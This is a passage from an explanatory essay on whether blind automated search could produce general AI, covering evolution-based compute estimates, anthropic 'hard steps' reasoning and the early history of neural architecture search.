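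The time each test takes also limits how much information the search can gain. Byrnes guesses that an early AGI candidate would need at least weeks or months to build up an understanding of the world. Suppose each round takes a month and the search keeps only the best of a thousand candidates. Picking one out of a thousand conveys about ten bits, so ten years would supply some 1,200 bits, or about 150 characters of text. Running a million candidates per round would only double that. Engineers could learn much more from the same experiments because they would look at why each candidate failed.

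Finally, Byrnes argues that a design nobody understands would run slowly. A computer chip can sort a list or look something up in memory very efficiently when programmed to. A search confined to networks that multiply matrices would have to build clumsy versions of sorting and memory from those multiplications. He expects the result to be many orders of magnitude slower than a version people had designed. A search over architectures could avoid some of this by including memory and sorting among its building blocks, but people would have to know these were worth including.

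Some of these arguments could also favor blind search. If learning algorithms are simple, they may also be short, and blind search finds short programs most easily. Shorter tests would also help, provided that early results predicted later ones.

Byrnes acknowledged that his argument might fail if the outer algorithm produced a system that already had a lot of knowledge and could also keep learning by itself. He doubted this would happen, partly because a system that already has the answers gains less from learning how to find them. But he granted that GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, was a learning algorithm in some sense, and that automated search had produced it. Later language models fit this case better. They can pick up a new notation from a document, or work through an unfamiliar program for hours, without any change to their weights, using a procedure that nobody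 wrote.

This seriously weakens the claim that people will write and understand every important learning algorithm. It gives less support to the case for brute-force search over architectures, because the search that produced these abilities was ordinary training inside an architecture that people had designed.

Some researchers doubt that the transformer is good enough. In September 2026 the Japanese company Sakana AI (2026) announced a Frontier Intelligence Group, founded on the premise that intelligence is not yet "solved". Llion Jones, Sakana's chief technology officer and one of the inventors of the transformer, has questioned whether scaling up transformers will be enough for AGI. The company points out that animals learn continuously and from much less data, and thinks it would be surprising if no major breakthroughs remained. It bases this view on a list of weaknesses in current systems,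 but concedes that scaling up might produce AGI anyway, in which case it would still want systems as efficient as the brain.

Much of Sakana AI's research uses evolutionary algorithms, a form of automated search. But its account of how breakthroughs happen suggests that a search that keeps only the highest-scoring candidates could miss them, because a new approach often starts out worse than the old one. A search that judged neural networks on their early results would have dropped them. They existed for decades before they began to outperform the alternatives across many fields in the mid-2010s, and researchers had to persist with them against the prevailing opinion.

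### Whether evolution's computing is a useful comparison

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, rejects using evolution to estimate how much computing AGI needs. His *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) is an imagined series of debates with forecasters, one of whom has added up the computing done by all the brains before modern humans. Yudkowsky replies that evolution and engineers use computing so differently that the total is irrelevant. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts. People see the mistake there because they know how differently brains and chips use energy. He thinks they would see it for computing too if they knew how brains and future AI systems compute.

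He thought the computing needed depends on how much people know about building minds. As that knowledge grows, the requirement falls, though nobody can graph it. He therefore considered an estimate based on repeating evolution bound to be too high, since the method appealed mainly because it required no idea of how to design a mind. He also doubted that extra computing could make up for missing knowledge at a steady rate. He found it absurd that the techniques of 2006 could have produced a professional-level Go program with only 8 to 16 times the computing of AlphaGo, the program that later beat top players.

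The blogger Scott Alexander reviewed this dispute in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). The title refers to Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, which combined several biological estimates, including one for the whole of evolution, and predicted AGI around the 2050s. Alexander finds that no shift of the kind Yudkowsky expected has made her framework useless, and that progress has continued to come from more computing and measurable gains in efficiency. But efficiency improved by about 200% a year instead of the 30% Cotra assumed, so Yudkowsky was right to expect AGI sooner.

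This record does little to support the evolutionary estimate. Alexander notes that Cotra's forecast barely changes if it uses only the estimate based on a single human brain. Gains of 200% a year compound to a factor of about 240 in five years, a large saving from better methods.

Yudkowsky's objection is strongest against using an estimate of evolution's total computation to predict when AGI will arrive. A defender of blind search can agree that the estimate is too high for people who know something about designing minds, and still treat it as an upper bound for people who know nothing about it. The upper bound holds only if evolution wasn't unusually lucky and the estimate includes the computation needed to simulate the environment, which evolution didn't have to simulate.

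## How much computing evolution used

Evolution's operations can't be counted directly, because animals don't do arithmetic. The usual substitute is an estimate of how much arithmetic a computer would need to imitate every nervous system that lived between the first neurons and the first humans. In the rule for how much computing a search uses, each animal is a candidate, and scoring it takes as much computing as running its brain for its lifetime.

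### Counting neurons

Shulman and Bostrom count only creatures with nervous systems. They leave out bacteria and their relatives, which outnumber insects by more than a hundred billion to one, because a programmer doesn't need to reinvent the chemistry of the cell.

Shulman and Bostrom begin their count of the world's neurons with insects, of which there are about 10^19. A honeybee has just under a million neurons, an ant about 250,000 and a fruit fly 100,000, while many smaller insects may have only a few thousand. If every insect had as many neurons as a fruit fly, insects would have 10^24 in total. They multiply this by ten to cover all other animals, which gives 10^25. Humans barely affect the total, because before agriculture there were fewer than 10 million people, with under 10^18 neurons between them.

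The cost of imitating a neuron depends on how much detail matters, and here the range is enormous. Shulman and Bostrom imagine replaying a billion years in one year, so the computer has to run a billion times faster than life. The rate it needs is:

rate = 10^25 neurons × 10^9 × FLOP/s per neuron

A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so multiplying the rate by that number gives the total.

| How the computer models a neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | Rate needed (FLOP/s) | Total (FLOP) |
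|---|---|---|---|
| Only as part of a larger group | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^42 |
| Very simply, one at a time | 1,000 | 10^37 | 3 × 10^44 |
| With realistic electrical behaviour | 1.2 million | 10^40 | 4 × 10^47 |
| In many separate compartments | 10^9 to 10^10 | 10^43 to 10^44 | 4 × 10^50 to 4 × 10^51 |

Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s. The upper end matches their inputs, but the lower end seems to be a thousand times too low. At 10^31 FLOP/s, each neuron would get one operation every 17 minutes.

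The slip affects their conclusion that a century of progress would not be enough to replay evolution. When they wrote, the fastest supercomputer managed 10^16 FLOP/s, and ordinary computers were gaining an order of magnitude every 6.7 years. A century at that pace adds 15 orders of magnitude and reaches 10^31 FLOP/s, almost exactly the lower end of their published range. The corrected lower end, 10^34, would take another twenty years to reach, so their inputs support the conclusion better than their published range does.

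### Counting worms

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast has a simpler calculation, known as the evolution anchor. Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, set out its inputs:

10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s per animal = 10^41 FLOP

The first number is roughly the time since neurons evolved. The second is the average number of animals alive at any moment. The third is the computing done by a nematode, a tiny worm, because for most of evolutionary history the typical animal was about that small. (Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives the total as 10^45, but Cotra's figure is 10^41.)

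Cotra's total is close to the lowest one in the table because her worms together perform 10^25 FLOP/s, which is what Shulman and Bostrom's 10^25 neurons would perform at one operation per second each. This agreement is little evidence that one operation per second is the right rate. The best-studied nematode has 302 neurons, so Cotra allows about 33 FLOP/s for each. A common estimate for the human brain, 10^15 FLOP/s for some 10^11 neurons, works out at 10,000 FLOP/s per neuron. Human neurons have unusually many connections, so an insect's should need fewer FLOP/s, but applying the human rate to all 10^25 neurons for a billion years would bring the total to 3 × 10^45 FLOP.

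Cotra gave the evolution anchor 10% of the weight in her forecast. She treated it as a soft upper bound on the computing needed, because she thought human engineers' methods should be at least as efficient as natural selection. She also expected the requirement to shrink as methods improved, to as little as a hundred-thousandth of its 2020 level.

### The world outside the brain

Jennifer Lin's review of Cotra's report, as summarised by Ahuja and Schmidt, lists three things a replay of evolution would need besides brains: a complex environment, simulated bodies to connect the brains to it, and a space of possible architectures as rich as the one evolution explored. Lin thought the environment could take a significant share of the total computing but didn't estimate how much.

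The forecaster Nuño Sempere suggested using the capacity of hardware that can run the computer game Minecraft, about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s, or that of a machine used for one simulation of the atmosphere, 4 × 10^13 FLOP/s. Over 10^16 seconds, these come to 5 × 10^27 and 4 × 10^29 FLOP. The larger figure is four trillionths of Cotra's total.

That is only enough compute for a single game world shared by 10^21 worms, however. If every worm needed its own world as detailed as Minecraft, simulating the environment would take 5 × 10^48 FLOP, and the brains would add a negligible amount. A compromise might use as much compute for the environment as for the brains. Spread over the Earth's surface, this would allow 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s per square metre, but each square metre also holds two million worms, so each worm's share would be about 10^4 FLOP/s.

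The estimate depends on how crude a simulated world can be while still allowing intelligence to evolve. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours on this question and gave up, because every choice of size, detail or duration was a guess. They also noticed that if someone chooses a smaller world, the estimate no longer rests on what evolution did, which was the reason for using evolution.

A blogger who writes as Meandering Moose goes to the other extreme. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* argues that counting only neurons makes sense for one person's learning, because the brain is the thing that improves. In evolution, the thing that improves is DNA. What an animal's neurons do matters only through its effect on survival and reproduction, and so does what its heart does, or the weather. An honest upper bound would therefore have to simulate everything down to the molecules:

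10^10 people × 10^28 atoms each × 10^6 for other life and the environment × 10^16 seconds = 10^60

This estimate assumes one operation per atom per second. The post gives 10^70, which Ahuja and Schmidt take to be a typo. Both numbers are far too low for a real molecular simulation, which usually advances in steps of about a millionth of a billionth of a second. One operation per atom per step would bring the total to 10^75.

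The argument about DNA is sound as a description of natural selection, but it doesn't follow that a replay of evolution has to simulate atoms. A chess program can learn from millions of games without simulating the wood of the pieces. Simulating every atom would avoid having to guess what to leave out, but it would take so much computing that the bound would be useless.

Lin's point about the missing space of architectures is harder to dismiss, and it bears more directly on architecture search. Brains have feedback connections throughout, change their own wiring during life, and update their state by more complicated rules than artificial networks do. She suggested estimating the size of a space that contains such designs and how much computing various methods would need to search it. An exhaustive search could serve as an upper bound. Nobody has done this calculation, partly because nobody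 knows how to describe the space. Cotra's total is based on the assumption that a programmer would start with a space at least as good as evolution's.

### An estimate from sunlight

Ege Erdil, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, used the energy in sunlight instead of counting animals. The Earth gets about 4 × 10^24 joules a year from the sun, and he calculated how much computing that could have powered. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at the temperature of the Earth's surface takes at least about 3 × 10^-21 joules. A year of sunlight could therefore power at most about 10^45 erasures.

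Erdil then applies three discounts. Each FLOP probably required 100 to 1,000 bit erasures. Real physical systems use 10,000 to 100,000 times the minimum energy. Only a hundredth to a thousandth of the energy went into processes relevant to evolution. He arrives at 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 over a billion years.

The discounts are rough, but the amount of sunlight is well known, so this upper limit on how much nervous systems computed is more reliable than one based on a guess about the average worm. A replay of evolution could still exceed the limit because, as Ahuja and Schmidt point out, simulating a process can take much more energy than the process itself.

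Ahuja and Schmidt tried to tighten Erdil's estimate. They converted sunlight into computing at the human body's rate per joule, which is presumably higher than the average rate for all sunlight. They report an upper bound of 2 × 10^40 FLOP and a best guess of 2 × 10^37, both below Cotra's figure.

Their result is hard to reproduce. A person runs on about 100 watts, so a brain that performs 10^15 FLOP/s gets 10^13 FLOP from each joule the body uses. A billion years of sunlight is 4 × 10^33 joules, which at that rate gives 4 × 10^46 FLOP. Even the lowest estimate they cite for the brain, 10^12 FLOP/s, gives 4 × 10^43. A single year of sunlight gives 4 × 10^37, close to their best guess, so they may have forgotten to multiply by a billion years. They may instead have meant to discount nearly all of the sunlight, but then their result is low because of that discount, not because of the body's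 efficiency. Either way, 2 × 10^40 is a weak reason to lower Cotra's estimate.

### What an engineer could skip

From an engineer's point of view, all of these totals include much waste. Besides the selection wasted on immune systems and lethal mutations, Shulman and Bostrom mention that evolution often doesn't favor intelligence. Bigger brains use more energy and take longer to mature, and learning has little time to be useful if most animals die young. Natural selection also gets stuck on designs that no small change can improve, whereas a programmer could loosen the selection for a while. And some kinds of mutation tend to have similar effects, but natural selection can't use that pattern to choose which ones to try.

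Testing a brain could also take much less time than the animal's whole life. A fruit fly lives for perhaps fifty days, or about four million seconds. If forty seconds of well-chosen tests were enough to rank its brain, that alone would cut the computing needed by a factor of about 100,000. Short tests would work less well for the animals of most interest here, which depend on learning and can't show how good they are until they have had time to learn.

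A search would need less computing if it could start with the brain of an ape from ten million years ago. If no more than 10 million of our ancestors were alive at any time since then, and each brain performed at most 10^15 FLOP/s, evolution from that ape to humans used no more than 3 × 10^36 FLOP, about a thirty-thousandth of Cotra's total. But nobody knows how to specify an ape's brain, and anyone who did would already have most of what the search was meant to find.

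Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argued that evolution is an inefficient way to optimise anything, and would have cut the evolution anchor's weight to 3%. The efficiency of ordinary training supports his view. It uses calculus to work out how to adjust a million parameters with a few times the computation of one test, whereas a program using only test scores would need about a million tests. But a blind search over architectures can't use this shortcut, so it keeps much of evolution's inefficiency where it matters most.

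Shulman and Bostrom write that the total savings "could be 5 or 10 or 25 orders of magnitude". Savings of 25 orders of magnitude would reduce the replay in the table that needs the most compute to 4 × 10^26 FLOP, slightly less than Grok 4 took to train. The same savings would reduce the replay that needs the least to 3 × 10^16 FLOP, which an H100 chip could perform in little more than a minute. That is implausibly little compute for producing general intelligence, so savings that large are plausible only if simulating the neurons takes a great deal of compute.

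### The gap to today's computers

Cotra's total is 2 × 10^14 times the 5 × 10^26 FLOP used to train Grok 4, in the largest known training run. The 700,000-chip data centre described earlier, running at 2.8 × 10^20 FLOP/s, would take about 11 trillion years to do that much computation, roughly 800 times the age of the universe. Somebody may have trained a larger model without disclosing it, but a run two or three times larger would barely change the comparison.

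Exponential growth makes the gap look deceptively small. If the largest training runs kept growing fivefold a year, they would reach 10^41 FLOP in about 20 years, or in 18 to 24 years across Epoch AI's range of fourfold to sixfold growth. The molecular estimate of 10^60 FLOP is ten billion billion times larger, yet at fivefold growth reaching it would take only 27 more years. These timelines therefore depend almost entirely on the assumption that growth continues. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* recounts a similar complaint about Cotra's whole forecast from the blogger nostalgebraist, who argued that if computing keeps getting cheaper for long enough, any method eventually becomes affordable, however absurd.

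Growth can't continue at this rate for that long. Epoch AI finds that about a third of the growth since 2018 came from longer training runs, and expects that lengthening them further may stop helping after 2027. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that the world's total stock of AI computing has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, which is slower than the growth of the largest runs. A single run can't use more chips than exist. At 3.3-fold a year, the gap would take 28 years to close.

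Energy is a harder limit. The data centre draws about 1.1 gigawatts, so it gets roughly 2.5 × 10^11 FLOP from each joule. At that efficiency:

10^41 FLOP ÷ (2.5 × 10^11 FLOP per joule) = 4 × 10^29 joules

The world uses about 6 × 10^20 joules of energy a year, counting all fuels and electricity. The replay would use as much energy as humanity would in nearly 700 million years at that rate, or as much as all the sunlight in Erdil's budget would supply in 100,000 years.

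Better chips would help, but Landauer's principle limits how much. At 100 to 1,000 bit erasures per FLOP, even a computer that wasted no energy would need between 3 × 10^22 and 3 × 10^23 joules, or 50 to 500 years of the world's energy use. Reversible computers, which avoid erasing information, could in theory use less, but nobody has built one that could do this kind of work. A full replay within 20 years would therefore need either a different kind of computer or far more energy than people have ever used.

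A partial replay that saved ten orders of magnitude would take 10^31 FLOP. At today's efficiency this would use about 7% of the world's energy for a year, and with fivefold annual growth, training runs would reach that size in about six years. If engineers could save fifteen orders, the replay would take 10^26 FLOP, which companies already use on a single model. Whether a replay is feasible therefore depends on how many orders of magnitude engineers could save, which nobody has managed to estimate.

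### One human lifetime

A much smaller biological estimate counts a single brain growing up. Byrnes (2021), in *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*, explains how Cotra arrived at it:

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds (about 30 years) = 10^24 FLOP

She then multiplied by a thousand, mostly because human technology tends to be less efficient than its biological counterpart and because AI systems were already using far more data than a person encounters in a lifetime. The result is 10^27 FLOP. She gave this estimate only 5% of the weight in her forecast.

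According to Ahuja and Schmidt, published estimates of the brain's computing speed range from 10^12 to 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s, so a lifetime could take between 10^21 and 7 × 10^30 FLOP. On the middle estimate, AI passed a lifetime's worth of computing some time ago. Google's language model PaLM, from 2022, took roughly 10^24 FLOP to train. Grok 4 took about 500 lifetimes' worth, which is half of Cotra's figure with the penalty included.

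Cotra doubted the lifetime estimate partly because it implied that several companies could already have afforded to train general intelligence in 2020, yet none had produced it. Byrnes replied that people can't run an algorithm they haven't discovered. He supposed, for the sake of argument, that the brain uses a learning algorithm quite unlike today's neural networks and that people will eventually work it out. In that case, training might cost less than $10 million, and the lack of success so far would not be evidence against such a low cost.

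He also objected to the factor of a thousand. The figure of 10^15 FLOP/s is already the computing needed to imitate a brain on silicon, so an extra penalty for using silicon counts the same thing twice. He expected a well-understood algorithm to need less computing than a brain simulation, just as a laptop can multiply two numbers far faster than it can simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator. That seems right if people understand the algorithm, but it doesn't help someone searching blindly for a design, who has no way to know which parts of the simulation are superfluous.

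If the middle estimate is about right, passing 10^24 FLOP shows that there is enough computing to train a brain-sized learner for a lifetime, but not that anyone has a suitable learner. A newborn's brain already has an architecture and learning rules that evolution produced, and the lifetime estimate leaves out the computing it took to find them. The evolution anchor counts that computing and almost nothing else. It is 17 orders of magnitude larger than the lifetime estimate, which is roughly how much more computing is needed to start without the design. Its 10^41 FLOP would be enough for 10^17 human lifetimes, while the computing used to train Grok 4 would be enough for 500.

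If general intelligence does appear at around 10^27 FLOP, the estimate Cotra trusted least will have been the closest. But current models use architectures designed by people and train on more text than anyone could read in thousands of years, so their success would be very weak evidence of how much computing a blind search needs.

### A loose upper bound

On Cotra's figures, training Grok 4 took as much computing as the world's nervous systems perform in 50 seconds. Ahuja and Schmidt became suspicious of the framework after a similar comparison put GPT-4's training at about two seconds. A few seconds of computing by worm brains seems too little to produce a system that writes essays. But engineers chose the design and the data, so the comparison supports Yudkowsky's objection to using evolution's total as a forecast. It leaves open whether the total is too high for someone who can't choose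 the design or the data.

The figure of 10^41 FLOP is an upper bound only under four assumptions. The first is that simulating the environment takes little compute. The second is that Earth wasn't unusually lucky, and Erdil estimates that correcting for luck could add up to six orders of magnitude. The third is that simple models of neurons are enough, since more detailed ones add up to ten orders of magnitude. The fourth is that the search starts with a way of describing designs that is as productive as the genome. Someone who doubts all four has no firm upper bound.

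Energy requirements alone rule out a full replay of evolution. A smaller one might work, but an engineer who cuts the computation by ten orders of magnitude has to decide which animals, parts of the environment and stretches of history didn't matter, and a wrong cut could remove something that intelligence needed. Each correct cut takes some knowledge of how intelligence arises, so a feasible version would be much less blind than evolution was.

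## Whether evolution was lucky

The estimate of 10^41 FLOP is based on evolution on Earth, the only planet where it is known to have produced human-level intelligence. If most planets with life end up with brains like ours, the estimate is a fair guide to how much computing a similar search would need. If only one in 10^1000 does, a search with that much computing would almost certainly fail.

People can't tell from their own existence whether evolution was lucky, because nobody is around to observe the planets where intelligence never evolved. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect. Shulman's *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?* contrasts intelligence with sonar. Sonar probably isn't extraordinarily hard to evolve, because if it were, people would most likely live on a planet without it. The same argument doesn't work for intelligence,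 because people could only have found themselves on a planet where it evolved.

### Two rules for reasoning about one's own existence

Philosophers disagree about what people should infer from the fact that they exist. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), people should reason as if they were randomly selected from all the observers in some reference class, such as the members of every evolved civilisation. Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), which Shulman and Bostrom combine with the SSA, one's own existence is also evidence for hypotheses on which many observers exist.

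Suppose the universe has a billion planets with life, and all civilisations have the same number of members. Suppose also that intelligence seems equally likely at first to be easy or hard to evolve. If it is easy, one in ten of these planets produces a civilisation, so there are 100 million civilisations. If it is hard, one in 100 million does, so there are ten.

Under the SSA, the odds stay even. Every observer finds that intelligence evolved on their planet, whichever hypothesis is true, so this discovery doesn't favour either of them. Under the SIA, the odds change in proportion to the number of observers:

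1 × (100,000,000 ÷ 10) = 10 million to one in favour of easy

Even if other evidence had made the hard hypothesis a thousand times more likely than the easy one, the SIA would still favour the easy one by 10,000 to one. With Shulman and Bostrom's figure of one planet in 10^1000, hardly any evidence could outweigh the SIA. They write that someone whose other evidence favoured hard evolution by a trillion trillion to one should still happily bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not that hard to evolve.

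The SIA counts only observers whose evidence matches one's own, so it doesn't most favour the hypothesis that intelligence evolves as easily as possible. If intelligence always evolved quickly, few civilisations would appear as late in their planet's history as ours did, and an older one might have colonised the Earth first. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that under the SIA, intelligence could still be some orders of magnitude rarer than one case per solar system.

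Some people reject the SIA because it settles a question about biology with almost no biological evidence. It also implies that anyone who gives any chance to a universe with infinitely many observers like themselves must become certain that they live in one. But the SSA has odd consequences too. It supports the Doomsday Argument, in which people's place in human history is evidence that humanity will probably end relatively soon. Several philosophers have defended the SIA as a reply to that argument.

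Evidence from evolution matters more under the SSA, as long as the selection effect didn't guarantee that we would observe it. Suppose sonar exists on either 1% or 100% of planets with observers, and both seem equally likely at first. Finding sonar on Earth makes the second hypothesis 100 times as likely as the first. To learn about intelligence in the same way, we need facts that could have turned out differently, such as when intelligence evolved and whether other animals came close to it.

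### The hard-steps model

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued from the timing of human evolution that intelligence was very improbable on any one planet. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) explain his reasoning in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*. Humans appeared about halfway through the sun's expected life of ten billion years. Carter saw no reason for evolution's pace to be connected to the life of a star, so he thought the average time needed to evolve intelligence was probably either much shorter or much longer than the sun's life. If it were much shorter, observers should find themselves on a young planet, but Earth was not young when humans appeared. Carter therefore favored the much longer time, which would mean that most planets never had observers and the few that did tended to get them late.

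His explanation was that evolution had to pass through a few hard steps. A hard step is a necessary event that would take longer, on average, than the whole period in which the planet is habitable. In the simplest model, the steps happen in a fixed order, and each has a small, constant chance per year once the one before it is complete. The chance of completing n hard steps in time t is then roughly proportional to t^n. Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, gives the average timing on the few planets that complete them all:

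average time of step m = m × habitable period ÷ (n + 1)

Carter assumed that the Earth would stay habitable for ten billion years, which fits one hard step. More recent estimates are five to six billion. With 5.7 billion years and four steps, the formula puts the steps at about 1.1, 2.3, 3.4 and 4.6 billion years. Humans appeared after about 4.5 billion years, so four steps fit well.

The timing of evolutionary steps is weak evidence of how hard each one was. Shulman and Bostrom quote the economist Robin Hanson's analogy, in which someone has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and the public hears only about successes. In those successes, a lock that takes a million years on average will usually have opened in under half an hour, about as quickly as one that normally takes ten hours.

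Earth should remain habitable for about another 1.1 billion years, and this remaining time limits how many hard steps there could have been. Hanson calculated that if there had been seven, only 21% of planets like Earth that evolved intelligence would have done so this early. The same reasoning gives about 1% for twenty steps and less than one in a billion for a hundred. So our ancestors can't have acquired hundreds of extremely improbable improvements by luck, one after another, over the past few billion years.

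A few steps could still have been extremely improbable. *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) concludes that the expected time for such steps to occur probably exceeds the Earth's lifetime, perhaps by many orders of magnitude. Timing barely distinguishes a hard step from an astronomically hard one, so the estimate of how far it exceeds the Earth's lifetime must depend heavily on prior assumptions.

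### Were there any hard steps?

Mills and colleagues surveyed the candidates other researchers had proposed. The five most popular were the origins of life, of oxygen-releasing photosynthesis, of cells with a nucleus, of animals, and of humans. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) notes that Carter himself named the genetic code and the final breakthrough in brain development.

Mills and colleagues doubt that any of the five was a hard step. They think humans appeared late because the Earth couldn't support them earlier. The air has reliably held enough oxygen for humans only in about the last 400 million years, or 9% of the Earth's history. This would undermine Carter's argument, because evolution could be quick once conditions allow it and still produce observers on an old planet.

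The candidate hard steps look improbable mainly because each seems to have happened only once. But rival lineages may have died out without a trace, or the first to succeed may have left no room for others. Around 100 million years ago, an amoeba called *Paulinella* began turning a captured bacterium into a permanent organ of photosynthesis. Biologists had long thought that complex cells had done this only once, with a different bacterium. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, and if they had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would have been able to tell. Mills and colleagues claim to have a plausible, testable alternative to the hard-steps model, not to have disproved it.

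Watson defends the model but accepts that the planet took time to change. Photosynthesis, for example, began hundreds of millions of years before oxygen built up in the air. He allows 1.5 billion years in all for such delays, which reduces the best fit from four hard steps to between two and three. One step is the appearance of humans, and he suggests photosynthesis and complex cells as the others. Clear signs of photosynthesis in another planet's atmosphere would count against his view.

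A programmer needs neither photosynthesis nor cells, so luck in those steps wouldn't make artificial evolution harder, but luck in the last step would. Watson counts that step as hard because he sees no fundamental reason why a technological species couldn't have appeared at any time in the past 500 million years. Ege Erdil, who made the estimate from sunlight, disagrees in the forum discussion *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*. He argues that apes became humans far too quickly for the change to be a hard step unless there were about a hundred such steps, which would contradict the rest of the timing.

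They disagree about when the wait for the last step began. In the simple model with three hard steps, about a quarter of successful planets would wait 500 million years or less for the last step, but fewer than one in a hundred would wait ten million years or less. If many kinds of animal could have taken the last step, we would expect, under the model, a long wait followed by success in one lineage. If only apes could have taken it, it happened too soon to have been very improbable.

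### Clever animals with distant common ancestors

The selection effect guarantees that our own ancestors became intelligent, but not that any other animals did. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago and had an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses still evolved large nervous systems and good memories, and they use tools. Crows, whose ancestors separated from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools from sticks and leaves. A captive crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose ancestors separated from ours about 100 million years ago, also use tools and have some sense of number.

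But similar abilities in distant relatives could come from a shared inheritance. Biologists argued for decades about whether birds and mammals inherited the brain circuits behind their intelligence from a common ancestor. Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) reports on studies that tracked the development of brain cells in chickens, mice and geckos. The adult circuits were very similar, but they formed at different times, in different orders and in different brain regions, and some used different types of neuron. This is strong evidence that birds and mammals evolved the circuits separately, though both inherited some of the same stretches of DNA that guide brain development and the neurons that inhibit other neurons.

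The case that intelligence evolved independently is even stronger for octopuses, whose brains look very different from ours. But octopus brains are also made of neurons, and according to Shulman and Bostrom nervous systems evolved only once. The lucky step may therefore have come before the common ancestor of octopuses and crows, in which case both would owe their intelligence to it. Shulman and Bostrom compare this to eyes, which evolved many times, but always with light-sensitive proteins that the common ancestor already had.

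A programmer might be able to skip that step too, because simple artificial neurons already exist, and detailed computer models predict the behaviour of real neurons well. But those models may leave out something important. Evolution could also have been lucky in how the first neurons were connected. If most early nervous systems could never develop into human-level brains, and whichever kind appeared first took over the planet, few planets would produce intelligence. On those that did, the timing would look normal and several lineages might become clever, so neither kind of evidence would reveal the luck.

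This possibility is especially worrying for a blind search over architectures, because designs that can grow into general intelligence could be extremely rare among those that do well early on. Shulman and Bostrom point out that engineers can abandon a dead end more easily than evolution can. However, the engineers would first have to recognise that a design was a dead end.

It is also unclear how far octopuses and crows are from human-level intelligence. Chess programs beat any person at chess, but nobody can extend their methods into general intelligence, and a crow's brain may be just as hard to extend. No other surviving species has reached our level, but this is weak evidence that the final step from animal to human intelligence is hard. The first species to reach that level may well take over the niche and drive its closest rivals to extinction, as humans may have done to the Neanderthals.

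### How much luck could add

If the Earth was lucky, 10^41 FLOP is too little compute for a search that must succeed reliably. The crudest correction would multiply this figure by the number of planets that fail for each one that succeeds. *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor* includes a calculation by Erdil, based on Hanson's model of alien civilisations that spread through space. The calculation suggests that roughly one planet in 10^20 produces such a civilisation, so the correction would raise the total to 10^61 FLOP.

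John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, objected that running many separate searches is much less useful than running one search for longer. A long search keeps each step it completes, while separate searches all start from the beginning. In the hard-steps model, doubling the time multiplies the chance of success by 2^n. To make up for a chance of one in 10^20, the search therefore needs only this much more computing:

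extra orders of magnitude ≈ 20 ÷ n

One hard step would add 20 orders of magnitude, two would add 10, and ten would add 2. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), which sets out the model of spreading civilisations, estimates that there were roughly 3 to 9 steps, which would add about 7 to 2 orders of magnitude. Ahuja and Schmidt report that Erdil concluded the increase could be up to six orders of magnitude, from 10^41 to 10^47 FLOP.

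The correction could be larger than six orders of magnitude. Watson's two or three steps would make it between seven and ten. The formula also works only if the steps are about equally hard. Suppose there were two steps, with chances of one in 100 and one in 10^18. Running the search a hundred times longer would make the first step likely, but the second would need a search 10^18 times longer. For an overall chance of one in 10^20, the correction is therefore at least 20 ÷ n orders of magnitude, and the timing of events on Earth can't show how much larger the true correction is.

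Ahuja and Schmidt explain that no correction for luck is needed if everything relevant to general intelligence evolved in the last ten million years, because that was too little time for a hard step. That is a strong assumption, because the apes of ten million years ago could already see, remember and learn. If those abilities are part of general intelligence, we also have to consider whether evolution was lucky before then.

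Shulman and Bostrom conclude that observation selection effects weaken the argument from evolution but "do not cripple" it. Under the SIA, they find strong support for the premise that intelligence isn't extremely hard to evolve. Under the SSA, they find mixed, perhaps moderate support, mostly because clever animals evolved several times and few hard steps can have occurred recently. Their evidence is strongest for the period after the first nervous systems. We can infer much less from it about how much luck it took to get a nervous system that could develop so far, and a search that starts with artificial neurons may or may not need the same luck.

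## What neural architecture search has found

Researchers have run many searches that start with artificial neurons. This work, called neural architecture search (NAS), was most active from 2016 to the early 2020s, before language models began to propose designs. It was the most direct test of whether automated search can find better networks than people can, though it used far less computation than evolution did. Most of the searches used CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes such as frogs and ships.

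### A controller trained by reinforcement learning

Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, set off this wave of research. They trained one neural network, the controller, to write descriptions of other networks. For each layer, the controller chose the height and width of the filters (small pattern detectors that slide across the image), the number of filters, and which earlier layers to connect to. A program then built the network, trained it for 50 passes through the data and measured its accuracy on 5,000 held-out images. Finally, the learning algorithm adjusted the controller:

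change to the controller ∝ (R − b) × ∇ log P(choices)

R is the reward, which rises with accuracy, and b is the average reward of recent candidates. The last factor is the direction to move the controller's weights to make the candidate's design choices more likely. The controller therefore becomes more likely to repeat those choices if the candidate beats the recent average, and less likely if the candidate falls short. The search was blind, because the controller started with no knowledge of images or networks and learned only from scores.

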